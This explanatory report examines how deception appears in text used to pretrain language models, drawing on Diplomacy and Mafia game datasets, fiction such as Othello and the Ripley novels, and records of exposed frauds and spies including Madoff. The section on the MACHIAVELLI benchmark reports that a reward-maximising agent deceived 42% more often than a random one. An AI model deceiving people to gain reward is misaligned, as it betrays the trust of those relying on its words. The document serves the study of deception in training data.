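Diplomacy is a board game about Europe on the eve of the First World War. Each of seven players runs a country and tries to capture 18 of the 34 cities that count towards victory. In every turn the players first negotiate, mostly in private and in pairs, and then all submit their orders at once. There are no dice, and an attack succeeds only with greater numbers, so players need allies' support, but any player is free to break a promise.

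Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected private messages from games of Diplomacy. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and receivers marked whether they thought it was one, though some labels are missing. The corpus contains 17,289 messages from 12 complete games, according to *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025). It also includes the season, the year and the players' scores at the time of each message. In one conversation, Russia and Turkey exchanged eleven messages over five years of game time, so even a long relationship may leave little text.

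In another exchange, the player for Russia wrote, "Also I will move Ukraine to gal. Could you support me there?" ("Gal" is Galicia, a neighbouring territory.) The player for Turkey replied, "yeah I dont mind support". Three kinds of evidence help to interpret these two lines:

- **The sender's label.** Russia marked the message as a lie, which nothing in its wording gives away. Turkey marked the reply as true, so the offer of help was sincere.
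- **The receiver's label.** Turkey's friendly answer suggests that the lie worked, but a wary player might have answered in the same way. Turkey's label for the incoming message is more direct evidence of what Turkey believed.
- **The orders.** These show whether the army in Ukraine went to Galicia. They cannot show what Russia intended when writing.

Lies are rare even in a game famous for betrayal. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) count 842 lies in *Should I Trust You?*, just under 5% of the messages, though another count of the same data gives 887, just over 5%. They sorted the lies by keyword and put 286, less than 1.7% of all messages, in a category for deceptive moves because they contained words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". Far fewer were classed as feigned friendship, false excuses or withheld information, and 459 fitted no category, including "I can settle for survival.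 Deal."

The figure of 286 is rough because sorting by keyword includes lies that mention a move only in passing and misses those that describe a move in other words. It also doesn't compare the lies with the orders that players later submitted.

### Promises that were sincere when made

Comparing messages with orders can show that a player broke a promise, but not whether the player meant it when making it. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a German player who agrees with England to move to Sweden, but goes to Denmark instead to hold off France and does not tell England. Germany may have meant to keep the promise, but the researchers still count this as deception because England acted on a false belief.

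Under a definition that requires intent, Germany deceived England if it kept quiet about the change of plan so that England would go on relying on the promise, but not if it simply forgot to mention the change. The deception would have begun when Germany decided to keep quiet, and would have consisted entirely of silence. The sender's label would not record this, because the only message about Sweden was true when Germany sent it. A corpus that labels messages one at a time will therefore undercount concealment, including concealment by some of the best players, who, as Wongkamjan and colleagues note, can deceive without ever saying anything untrue.

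The same researchers ran 24 shorter games in which people played against one another and against Cicero, a Diplomacy program built by Meta. The people marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, but only 45 of those went to other people. Receivers suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages between people, and only five of those were marked as lies. Software that compared promises with orders flagged 35 broken commitments in the same messages, though in a separate check only about half of the cases it flagged were real. There was little overlap between the messages marked as lies, those that receivers suspected and those flagged as broken promises.

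*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used an older collection of 249 online games with 145,000 messages. It identified betrayals from the players' orders alone, without labels from the players. It defined a friendship as two players supporting each other with their moves over at least three seasons, and a betrayal as a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts. A season lasted nine days on average, so a betrayal came after about four weeks or more of friendship.

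In one game Austria called a German proposal "a perfect plan", thanked Germany warmly and invaded straight afterwards. The orders show when Austria attacked but not when it decided to, so it could have been planning the deception for anything from a few hours to the whole length of the friendship.

### Mafia on a public forum

In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the Mafia and know who the other members are. The rest are townspeople, who know only their own roles. During each "Day" the players argue about whom to vote out, and the Mafia members pretend to be townspeople looking for the Mafia. During each "Night" the Mafia secretly eliminates a player. The town wins by voting out all the Mafia.

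In games of Mafia on the forum Mafiascum, a Day usually lasts two weeks and players must post at least every 48 hours. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) contains 685 of these games. It combines each player's posts from a game into one document, for a total of 9,676 documents averaging 3,940 words. Roles are random, and the moderator announces a player's role when the others vote that player out, so the role labels are reliable. But they apply to players, not individual sentences, and much of what a Mafia member writes over several weeks is true.

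In a forum game of Mafia, a member of the Mafia who survives two or three game Days has to keep up a false identity in writing for a month or more, while a dozen people reread old posts for contradictions. This deception lasts far longer than the lies in the diaries. People play the game on public web pages of the sort that developers crawl, which is evidence that web text contains long deceptions as well as brief lies.

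In an analysis of Mafia games for new players, a forum member found that votes removed Mafia members more often than expected by chance in most situations, but not at the start of a game. This may be because a false identity gets harder to keep up as evidence builds, though de Ruiter and Kachergis point out that some townspeople also have special powers that help them find the Mafia.

A model may still learn little about how these deceptions unfold. The documents from one game come to about 66,000 tokens, eight times the length of an *Olmo 3* pretraining window, so a lie from the first Day and its exposure will seldom appear in the same window. The public thread also omits the private messages in which the Mafia choose their victims, so it contains the deceivers' public statements but not their planning.

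### Fourteen datasets and their horizons

*UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines fourteen English datasets of truthful and deceptive text, including the Diplomacy and Mafiascum collections. The table uses the paper's figures, except for the last column, which is inferred from how each dataset was created.

| Dataset | Content | Items | Deceptive (%) | Average tokens | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
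| Open Domain Deception | Single sentences | 7,168 | 50 | 9 | One statement |
| Cross-cultural Deception; Deceptive Opinion | Short essays, half of them against the writer's real opinion | 3,700 | 50 | 66–80 | One essay |
| Box of Lies | Television guests describing what is in a box | 501 | 80 | 12 | Until the opponent guesses |
| Bluff the Listener | Radio stories, most of them invented | 753 | 67 | 242 | Minutes |
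| Miami University database | Interviews about people the speaker likes or dislikes | 320 | 50 | 132 | One interview |
| Five sets of reviews | Genuine and fake reviews of books, hotels and products | 124,557 | 16 | 117–177 | One text, with no fixed end if it is online |
| Real-life Trial Data | Statements from court hearings | 121 | 50 | 80 | At least until the verdict |
| Diplomacy | Private messages between players | 17,289 | 5 | 25 | One turn for a false promise, several for a false alliance |
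| Mafiascum | All of one player's posts in a game | 9,676 | 23 | 4,691 | Up to several weeks |

Most of the rows have very short horizons, and short deceptions make up most of the items but not most of the text. Mafiascum supplies only 6% of the items but about two thirds of the tokens, because its players keep up their deceptions in writing for weeks. If other forums are similar, long deceptions could take up more of a corpus than short ones.

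### Why games are a special case

The rules of Mafia ensure that deceivers are revealed even when they win. Mafiascum therefore largely avoids a bias in records of fraud, which omit successful deceivers who were never caught, and it includes writing by both skilled and clumsy deceivers. In Diplomacy, the end of each turn exposes false promises about moves, but only the labels reveal a player's false excuses or feigned friendship.

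Mafia players are also allowed to lie, and everyone expects it. Velutharambath and Klinger describe how people usually assume that others are telling the truth. That assumption helps a bookkeeper who steals from a trusting employer avoid getting caught. Mafia players look for liars throughout the game, so a deceiver there faces much more suspicion than most deceivers do. However, the deceiver only has to write convincing posts, with no bank records or receipts to falsify.

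A player whose lie fails loses little more than the game. One Mafiascum account played in 57 of the collected games, and its owner could try a bold lie in one and start again in the next. A person who might lose a job or a marriage has good reason to lie less often and more carefully. Game transcripts therefore probably contain more risky lies, and more open discussion of lying, than text from people with more at stake.

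### How far the datasets resemble web text

Together the fourteen datasets contain about 68 million tokens, or roughly 0.001% of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. Seven include lies that people told because researchers asked them to. In eight, about half the items are deceptive, compared with 5% of the messages in Diplomacy, so these datasets cannot show how common deception is in ordinary writing. The lies in different datasets do not seem to have much in common, since classifiers trained on one dataset generally did worse on the others.

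Mafiascum and the reviews taken from real websites are the closest to ordinary web text. The Diplomacy messages were private, and much of the rest is speech that researchers transcribed or text they commissioned. Diaries and games record only what individuals do to one another, so it is almost inevitable that they support the claim that everyday lying is interpersonal. They do not measure how much text concerns deception by companies or governments.

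The need for labels also keeps the horizons short, because someone who knows the truth has to be willing to record it, whether that is the liar, a moderator or an experimenter. A researcher can pay someone to write one false hotel review but cannot ask them to keep a secret from a spouse for ten years. The short horizons in the table therefore partly reflect how researchers obtain labels, and they are weak evidence about how long deceptions last in unlabelled text.

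## Deception in fiction

Fiction writers decide what every character knows, so they need nobody to label the lies. A novel or play can show a deceiver's private reasoning alongside what they say aloud and what the victim believes. Court records and news reports usually contain only what the deceiver said and anything they later admitted.

### One deception in *Othello*

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, the soldier Iago deceives his general, Othello, into believing that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio. Iago first gets Cassio drunk and has him provoked into a brawl, and Othello dismisses Cassio for it. The table shows the next few steps, from the end of Act 2 into Act 3.

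| What happens | What Iago knows and intends | What Othello believes | What the others know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago advises Cassio to ask Desdemona to plead for his job. | Alone on stage, Iago explains that he will tell Othello she is pleading out of lust. | Cassio disgraced himself, and Iago loyally tried to play it down. | Cassio thinks the advice is friendly. |
| Cassio leaves Desdemona as Othello approaches. Iago mutters, "Ha! I like not that." | Cassio came only about the job. | Something has troubled Iago. | Cassio and Desdemona know why he came. |
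| Othello asks whether that was Cassio. Iago replies that Cassio would never "steal away so guilty-like". | It was Cassio. Iago wants Othello to connect him with guilt. | It was Cassio. | Neither knows what Iago has said. |
| Desdemona openly asks Othello to take Cassio back. | This is the request Iago planned for. | His wife wants a favour, and he agrees to it. | Desdemona thinks she is helping a friend. |
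| Iago asks whether Cassio knew about Othello's courtship, then avoids explaining why he asked. | Iago has nothing to report and pretends to be holding it back. | An honest man must have a serious reason to hesitate. | Cassio carried messages between the couple, as Othello knows. |

Iago tells few outright lies in this exchange. He pretends not to believe that the man was Cassio, but otherwise relies on a mutter, some questions and a show of reluctance. From a transcript of the conversation alone, he would seem to be a loyal subordinate with an awkward suspicion. The audience knows he is deceiving Othello because he has already announced his plan. It also knows the plan is working because Othello, once alone, says "This fellow's of exceeding honesty".

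Iago states his plan about a thousand words before he begins to carry it out with "I like not that", so both could fall within one *Olmo 3* pretraining window. His wife, Emilia, exposes him in the final scene, more than 10,000 words later, so a model could connect the plan with its execution more easily than with its failure.

A fictional deceiver's private reasoning is invented, however. A soliloquy is evidence of how a playwright thought a deceiver might reason, and the playwright may have been wrong. Iago gives several motives for hating Othello, and critics have long doubted that any of them explains what he does.

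Some writers also withhold the deceiver's thoughts. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), the narrator is the murderer and leaves the killing out of his story until the last chapters. This is a rare case of a novelist deceiving the reader.

### An index of deceits in folk tales

The American folklorist Stith Thompson compiled the best-known classification of deceits in stories as part of the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*. A motif is a recurring element of a tale, such as a character, an object or an event. The index fills six volumes and sorts motifs into 23 lettered themes, and folklorists still use it, according to *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026). It contains 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs, with references to tales from more than 614 collections (Yarlott and Finlayson, *Learning a Better Motif Index*, 2016).

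Chapter K covers deceptions. The examples below come mainly from the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives*, which applies Thompson's numbers to medieval German stories, and from *ENG 275*, a Hollins University library guide for a course on speculative fiction.

| Numbers | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| K0–99 | Contests won by deception | Someone else secretly takes the contestant's place |
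| K100–299 | Deceptive bargains | A debtor has the creditor declared insane |
| K300–499 | Thefts and cheats | One thief distracts the owner while another steals |
| K500–699 | Escape by deception | A captive pretends to be dead |
| K700–799 | Capture by deception | The Trojan horse |
| K800–999 | Fatal deception | A host invites enemies to a banquet and kills them |
| K1000–1199 | Deception into self-injury | A liar makes friends into enemies |
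| K1200–1299 | Deception into a humiliating position | A woman persuades Aristotle to let her ride him like a horse |
| K1300–1399 | Seduction or deceptive marriage | A man enters the women's quarters dressed as a woman |
| K1400–1499 | Dupe's property destroyed | No group in the German index |
| K1500–1599 | Deceptions connected with adultery | A wife hides her lover from her husband |
| K1600–1699 | Deceiver falls into own trap | An ogre is tricked into killing its own children |
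| K1700–2099 | Bluffing, disguise, imposture and hypocrisy | A sham physician |
| K2100–2399 | False accusations, traitors and other deceptions | Potiphar's wife accuses Joseph |

Nearly all of these deceptions are interpersonal, and most are brief. To Masa Site, a folklore website, summarises a tale in which the deception takes a few moments. A fox and a bear argue over stolen food, and the fox denies the theft and touches an iron trap as an oath. The bear does the same, but hits the iron so hard that the trap catches its paws.

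No count of motifs by chapter seems to be readily available, so the size of chapter K relative to the others is uncertain. The numbering runs to 2,399 in chapter K and only to 357 in chapter Z, the miscellaneous chapter, but it is a poor guide to size because a single number may have many sub-motifs or none.

The evidence of how often the motifs appear is better for animal tales. Nakawake and Sato (2019), in *Systematic quantitative analyses reveal the folk-zoological knowledge embedded in folktales*, studied 382 summaries of animal tales from an international catalogue of folk-tale plots. Editors had already tagged the summaries with Thompson's motifs. Motifs from his chapter on deception were the most frequent, ahead of those from the chapters on "the wise and the foolish" and animals. Deception was especially common in tales about wild animals, or wild and domestic animals together, and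 in pairs such as predator and prey.

Nakawake and Sato think this suggests that folk tales pass on knowledge about dangerous animals. The result shows how heavily one old branch of fiction relies on deceit, though foxes and wolves may well be more deceitful than the characters in other folk tales. The count also treats each plot equally, however often people have retold it.

Thompson's index favours unusual deceits. Yarlott and Finlayson explain that he listed elements that were out of the ordinary, because storytellers tend not to preserve commonplace ones. A white lie about a friend's haircut, for example, would be unlikely to appear. The index is therefore a poor guide to how often characters tell minor lies.

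### How folk tales treat deceivers

"Deceiver falls into own trap" takes up 100 of the 2,400 numbers in chapter K, or about 4%. Several other groups, such as "escape by deception", are named after the deceiver's success. These groups don't show that deceivers in folk tales usually escape punishment, because Thompson put punishments in chapter Q and reversals of fortune in chapter L. A single tale can have a successful trick under K and the trickster's downfall under Q. According to Hollins University's guide, folk tales often end with a terrible punishment for the villain.

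Exposure doesn't always end a deception. In *Tristan*, a romance that Gottfried von Strassburg wrote in about 1210, Tristan and Isolde are lovers, and Isolde is married to Tristan's uncle, King Mark. The Austrian Academy's index lists five passages from the romance in which somebody observes and exposes an affair, and six in which an adulteress outwits her husband. The two kinds alternate over nearly 5,000 lines, and in the last passage the wife outwits her husband again.

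Isolde swears an "equivocal oath", one that is true but misleading, in the middle of this sequence. She arranges for Tristan, disguised as a pilgrim, to carry her ashore and fall down with her in his arms. She then swears that no man has ever lain in her arms except her husband and that poor pilgrim. Isolde has to keep repairing her deception under repeated suspicion, which makes it much closer to a long concealment than anything in the tale of the fox and the bear.

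### Deceptive choices in interactive fiction

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text games that researchers use to test whether AI agents behave unethically. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. The games are choose-your-own-adventure stories, in which the player reads a scene and picks what the main character does next. Because people wrote the games, the labels on the scenes also measure what human authors put into interactive fiction.

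The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including killing, stealing and spying. The deception label covers whether the player lies, misleads or deceives others, and its listed examples are white lies, lying by omission, impersonation, cheating and fraud. Mujtaba and colleagues used "gold-standard" labels, their term for labels that combine the judgements of several experts.

They name deception among the most frequent violations, along with physical and non-physical harm. Broken promises, which have a separate label, did not make their top ten. They report the overall distribution as a chart without exact figures, but the scores of the classifiers they trained to detect each violation allow a rough estimate. If a classifier has accuracy A, finds a share R of the true cases and has an F1 score of F (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), then:

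share of choices with the violation = F(1 − A) / [2R(1 − F)]

For deception, an accuracy of 0.906, a recall of 0.853 and an F1 score of 0.435 give an estimate of 4.2% of the choices in the test games. The same calculation gives 4.0% for physical harm, 2.1% for non-physical harm and about 1% each for manipulation and killing. These estimates are approximate. For killing, Mujtaba and colleagues mention nearly 100 examples against almost 20,000 choices without it, which suggests a figure closer to 0.5%.

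The rate of about 4% is close to the share of Diplomacy messages that players marked as lies, although a choice in a story differs from a message in a game. The rate omits some of the deception in the text because the label covers only what the player's character does, so a villain who lies to the player throughout a game would not count. The label also doesn't record how long a deception lasts or whether anyone discovers it, so it cannot be used to test those parts of the claim.

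Mujtaba and colleagues found that choices that involved deception and spying tended to include less killing and physical harm. They suggest that writers often offer deceit as a milder alternative to violence. If so, the deceptive choice in these stories is often the more decent one, such as lying to a guard whom the hero would otherwise have to kill.

The writers also seem to reward deceit, though less than most other wrongdoing. In ten of the games, Mujtaba and colleagues trained a program to collect as many points as possible. It deceived 42% more than a program that chose at random, and committed 62% more violations overall. The evidence is weak, because the results varied enormously between games and a player who survives longer has more chances to lie.

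### Lies on television

The clearest counts of lies in fiction come from television comedies. In *Lying in Familial Relationships as Portrayed in Domestic Sitcoms Since the Recession*, Bressler (2014) recorded 589 lies in 84 episodes of family sitcoms from Disney-owned companies, or about seven per episode. Real people lie far less often. In a survey of 1,000 American adults by Serota et al., 60% reported telling no lies in the previous 24 hours.

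The comparison isn't exact, because an episode has several characters and may cover more than one day. The rate per word is more useful for a model, because it learns from words. If a family sitcom episode lasts 22 minutes and the characters speak 150 words a minute, seven lies come to one per 470 words. The rate is similar in the messages from Diplomacy, a board game famous for betrayal, at about one lie per 500 words.

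The sitcom count helps assess the third part of the claim, that deception in text is mostly fictional. In the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted, personal blogs make up about twelve times as much of the text as creative writing. If all creative writing contained lies at the same rate as these sitcoms, it would contain more lies in total than the blogs, provided the blogs averaged fewer than one lie per 5,600 words or so. The rate in blogs could be that low, but sitcom plots depend unusually heavily on lies, and nobody seems to have made a comparable count for novels.

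Studies differ on why sitcom characters lie. *Lying in prime time* (1992) found that they lied mainly out of self-interest. Another analysis of television families found that they lied most often to spare others, and that most of their lies went undetected. The low rate of detection is evidence, at least for small lies in comedies, against the fourth part of the claim, that deceptions in text are mostly exposed.

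### What plots do to a deception

In fiction, the author decides whether a lie works. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes how, in MACHIAVELLI, a given choice in a given scene always leads to the same next scene. If a lie fools a guard for one player, it fools him for every player who tells it in that scene, however implausible it is. In life, the same lie might work on a tired guard and fail on an alert one.

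Authors may also choose outcomes to make a moral point. In Bressler's sitcoms, family members who lied to outsiders for money tended to be rewarded, while those who lied to start or keep a relationship were punished. A reader would learn something from these outcomes about the writers' views of family life, but little about which lies people believe.

Most plots also need a reversal, and exposing a secret is an easy way to produce one. Serious wrongdoers on television do tend to be punished. Across 485 Dutch prime-time programmes from 2012, about 65% of the people and characters who broke a law or a social or professional norm were punished, and 27% faced no consequences. Villains were punished more often than characters who mixed good and bad. These figures cover news and entertainment as well as fiction, and all kinds of wrongdoing as well as deceit. Together with the sitcom results, they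 suggest that exposure is common for the large deceits that drive a plot and less common for small, incidental lies.

In fiction, coincidence often produces what a real deceiver would have to arrange. Iago needs physical evidence against Desdemona, and she happens to drop the handkerchief Othello gave her. Emilia finds it and gives it to Iago, who leaves it in Cassio's room. Cassio then gives it to his mistress, who angrily returns it while Othello watches from hiding. Iago did not arrange her visit, yet it convinces Othello more than anything Iago has said. A real embezzler can't expect such luck and has to prepare false invoices every month.

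Fiction also skips uneventful time. The events of *Othello* after the characters reach Cyprus seem to take less than two days, although Cassio's mistress complains that he has stayed away for a week. Critics call this "double time". The audience must believe there was enough time for an affair, but Iago's plot must also move too fast for the characters to check his claims with each other. A novelist can write that three years passed and so skip most of the work of keeping a secret, which includes remembering old lies, answering routine questions and resisting the temptation to confess.

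### Deceivers who last

Some well-known novels avoid these distortions. John le Carré, a former British intelligence officer, wrote several about people who keep up a false life for decades. In *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (1974), a senior British intelligence officer has been working for the Soviet Union for many years. The story follows the investigator, George Smiley, as he reconstructs the deception from old files and the memories of former colleagues. The reader learns a great deal about how such a deception is uncovered, but little about the traitor's thoughts while it is working.

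*A Perfect Spy* (1986) is a good example of a long deception told from the inside. Its main character, Magnus Pym, has spied for the other side for much of his career, and he writes an account of his life while his colleagues hunt for him. He describes how he learned as a boy to be whatever each listener wanted, and how he later kept his loyalties separate. The novel still ends in exposure, as does Smiley's investigation, so both books support the fourth part of the claim but contradict the second.

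Patricia Highsmith's novels about Tom Ripley are a stronger counterexample. In *The Talented Mr. Ripley* (1955), Ripley murders a rich acquaintance, Dickie Greenleaf, and lives in Italy under his name. Highsmith stays close to Ripley's thoughts and shows much of the work of maintaining the impersonation. He types letters in Greenleaf's style, practises his signature, and has to remember who has met him under which name. He forges a will and inherits Greenleaf's money, and no court convicts him in any of the five novels.

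Fiction can fill the gap that undiscovered concealments leave in factual text, because it can show a concealment that no character ever discovers, along with the reasoning that sustained it. But the author decides whether the concealment succeeds. In Patricia Highsmith's *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, a police officer who has questioned Ripley while he was posing as Greenleaf later questions him under his own name and fails to recognise him. The scene is not evidence that a real officer would make the same mistake.

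Even Highsmith skips the several years in which Ripley keeps the murder secret. The first novel ends before them, and the second, *Ripley Under Ground* (1970), begins after them, when he is living comfortably in a French country house with a wealthy wife.

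## Frauds, spying and conspiracies described after exposure

Investigators of long, real deceptions try to reconstruct the uneventful years that novelists tend to skip. After a fraud or a spy is exposed, they read old files, question the people involved and publish what they find. Some of their reports describe deceptions that lasted decades, but the writers always knew how the deception had ended.

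### What each kind of document covers

The purpose of a document largely determines what it contains about the deceiver's method, how long the deception lasted and what ended it.

| Document | Method | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indictment | The acts that make up each crime | Starts at the earliest date prosecutors expect to prove | Often missing, because it is no part of the crime |
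| Trial record and judgment | Detailed evidence from witnesses and files | Both sides may dispute it | Included if a witness describes it |
| Guilty plea | What the defendant admits | The defendant's own dates | Often only the arrest |
| Regulator's findings or inquiry report | Mainly what inspectors saw or missed | Dates of complaints and inspections | A central subject |
| Journalism | A simplified outline | Round figures that later reports revise | Prominent, because it is the news |
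| History | Whatever the other documents contain | Usually the best estimate, but years late | One link in a chain of causes |

An indictment can run to a hundred pages without showing what mistake, if any, exposed the deceiver. An inquiry report is a better source for that.

### How long discovered workplace frauds last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a collection of cases every two years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), investigators described 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

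| Months to detection | Share of cases (%) | Median loss (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 33 | 40,000 |
| 7–12 | 23 | 100,000 |
| 13–18 | 9 | 150,000 |
| 19–24 | 13 | 168,000 |
| 25–36 | 9 | 250,000 |
| 37–48 | 4 | 429,000 |
| 49–60 | 4 | 800,000 |
| More than 60 | 5 | 1,115,000 |

Two thirds of these frauds lasted more than six months, which does not fit the second part of the claim, that deceptions in text are mostly short. Most also took continuing work, since the perpetrators tried to conceal all but 11% of them. The most common method of concealment was creating false paper documents.

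The figures are also weak evidence that some fraudsters are much harder to catch than others. If every fraud had the same constant chance of ending each month, a median of 12 months would mean that 29% ended within six months and 3% lasted more than five years. The actual shares are both higher, at 33% and 5%, as one would expect if some fraudsters hid their frauds well and others did so badly. But the differences are small and could have other explanations.

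How long a fraud lasts depends on the fraudster's position and on who is looking for it, as well as on skill. The median duration was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Frauds uncovered by surveillance or monitoring had lasted 6 months, against 24 for those the organisation learned about from the police. Tips exposed 43% of frauds and confessions 1%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

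ACFE accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who was responsible. The collection therefore contains no undiscovered frauds, which are probably the majority at large companies if Dyck and colleagues are right. ACFE also asked each investigator for the largest case they had handled in the period. Frauds with larger losses tend to last longer, so the median duration of all discovered frauds is probably below 12 months.

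Few of these cases are likely to have left much public text. The organisations referred 54% of them to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so about 39% of all cases ended in one. Among organisations that did not refer their cases, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Only 1% of victims alerted the media. Some discovered frauds may therefore appear in a corpus only as part of ACFE's aggregate figures.

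### How long discovered spies last

The US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans who spied against their own country. It covered 173 people by 2008, and researchers drew largely on open sources, according to beSpacific, a legal research site.

Among the cases known by the early 2000s, the authorities intercepted 26% of these spies at their first attempt and caught 47% within the first year. Members of the armed forces, who tended to be younger, failed at the first attempt more often than civilians (37% compared with 17%).

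The high rate of early failure is partly due to the 26% who never passed anything on. Of the rest, only about 28% (21 out of every 74) were caught within a year. Most people who began spying therefore kept it secret for longer than the median fraud in ACFE's collection. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, spied undetected for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) recounts how his arrest in 1985, a year when the authorities caught ten other American spies, led to the founding of PERSEREC.

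PERSEREC's public studies omit undiscovered spies and some discovered ones. History News Network quotes a warning from the 2002 edition that government records include more cases that are classified. Companies may keep frauds out of the public record to avoid embarrassment, and governments may keep spying cases out of it to protect their secrets.

### Three starting dates for one fraud

Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York financier, took money from thousands of clients and promised to invest it in shares and options. Instead, he left it in a bank account and paid withdrawals from clients' deposits, a fraud called a Ponzi scheme. Clients lost $17.5 billion of the money they had deposited, according to Bloomberg (2014).

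Madoff confessed in December 2008, but the length of the fraud is still uncertain:

- **About 17 years.** Madoff, in *Full Text*, his statement to the court in March 2009, dated the start to the early 1990s.
- **At least 19 years.** Criminal charges against his finance chief, Frank DiPascali, in a document that the SEC has published, dated it to the 1980s or earlier.
- **More than 35 years.** In 2014 a jury convicted five former employees. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014) puts the start in the early 1970s or before.

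The documented length of the fraud doubled in five years, although the fraud had already ended. An early newspaper article and a later history of the case would give a model very different examples of how long a deception can last. All three dates are far outside the claim's typical range.

### The inquiries that Madoff survived

After Madoff's arrest, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked its inspector general, David Kotz, why it had missed the fraud. His office searched about 3.7 million e-mails, interviewed 122 people and wrote a report of more than 450 pages. Kotz (2009) summarised the findings for the US Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*.

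The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and knew of two 2001 articles that questioned his unusually steady profits. It carried out three examinations and two investigations but never checked with an independent party whether he had made the trades he reported.

| Inquiry | What prompted it | How close the SEC came |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme | Staff got the central share depository's records from Madoff, not from the depository |
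| First examination of 2004–05 | A hedge fund manager's complaint | Staff drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it |
| Second examination of 2004–05 | Sceptical e-mails between employees of another firm | An institution that Madoff claimed to trade through reported no activity, and nobody followed this up |
| Investigation from 2006 | A complaint with about 30 warning signs, which called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" | An industry body reported that Madoff held no options on a given date, and staff took no further steps |

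The two examinations of 2004–05 overlapped, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it. Surviving an inquiry also strengthened the fraud. CBS News' *Madoff Thought SEC Was in the Dark* reports that clients sometimes asked Madoff when the SEC had last examined the firm, and he would tell them the date. Kotz found that this reassured people who were unsure whether to invest.

In ACFE's collection, workplace frauds most often end because of a tip, but six complaints failed to end Madoff's. Kotz does not identify any of the complaints as coming from inside Madoff's firm, although at least 14 people eventually pleaded guilty or were convicted.

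Madoff's fraud ended when clients asked for more money than he had during the financial crisis of 2008, not because of an inquiry or a slip. Such a fraud gets harder to maintain with time because the invented profits are owed to clients. The SEC (2009) put the false returns at 10% to 17% a year. At 10%, a client who deposited $1 million in 1992 would have seen a balance of about $4.6 million by 2008, and could have asked for all of it. Someone hiding a single old theft has no growing debt, and may find the secret easier to keep each year as records disappear and memories fade. Madoff's fraud is therefore weak evidence of how other kinds of concealment tend to end.

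### What the record shows about daily upkeep

The trial of the five employees produced the most detailed evidence of how the fraud worked. Staff used old share prices to invent trades that gave the profits Madoff had chosen in advance. One employee checked the main bank account every day. Two programmers wrote software that produced false records for inspectors. According to a transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2014), a prosecutor said that employees were continually making such records "in the background" in case somebody asked for them.

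Investigators found much of this paperwork in storage boxes, filing cabinets and computer systems from the 1980s, according to Arkansas Online (2014). Readers can learn from it that a long fraud takes routine clerical work by many people. Such work is almost entirely missing from *Othello* and even from Highsmith's novels.

But the evidence clusters around times when the deception was at risk of exposure. DiPascali testified that when regulators came close in 1992, Madoff had his inner circle rush to re-create years of false account documents (Carrier Management, 2013). The next complaint in Kotz's chronology after that year dates from May 2000. The fraud continued throughout those eight years, but Kotz's testimony records almost nothing from them, because his inquiry was into why inspectors failed and so covered little about periods without inspections.

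The accounts also record little ordinary talk, such as how staff answered a client's unexpected question or what they told new colleagues. They include just as little of Madoff's thinking, far less than Shakespeare gives of Iago's reasoning about a plot that lasts a few days. Madoff did tell Kotz that he had expected to be caught sooner or later and that this "was the nightmare I lived with", according to Truthout's *Ponzi Schemer Madoff Describes SEC Investigator as an "Idiot"*.

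Some of the missing detail may be in the full trial transcript, which had reached page 4,861 by December 2013, more than three months before the verdict. Those pages hold roughly a million words, enough to fill more than 150 *Olmo 3* pretraining windows. People are much more likely to copy and discuss a two-page press release than such a long transcript, so a web corpus probably contains many summaries of how the deception was kept up and few full descriptions.

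### How hindsight shapes the accounts

Once investigators know that someone is guilty, they can search the past for signs of it. Kotz's staff sensibly searched for e-mails containing the word "Madoff", but in his testimony he did not compare them with complaints about firms that turned out to be honest. Readers therefore can't tell how unusual the warnings looked when they arrived.

ACFE's figures have the same gap. In its collection, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. The signs include refusing to take holidays and being under excessive pressure at work, and plenty of honest people do the first and suffer the second. Suppose that one employee in a hundred is committing fraud and that 40% of honest employees show at least one sign. Then:

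share of employees with a sign who are fraudsters = (0.01 × 0.84) / (0.01 × 0.84 + 0.99 × 0.40) ≈ 2%

Noticing a sign would raise the probability of fraud only from 1% to 2%. The 40% is an assumption, but we need a figure like it to judge how useful a warning sign is, and accounts of exposed fraud seldom provide one.

What people consider a warning sign can also change. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) interviewed a lawyer who had worked on the 1992 investigation of a firm that had offered "100%" safe investments. The lawyer did not recall the offer being a warning sign at the time, but agreed in 2009 that it would be one.

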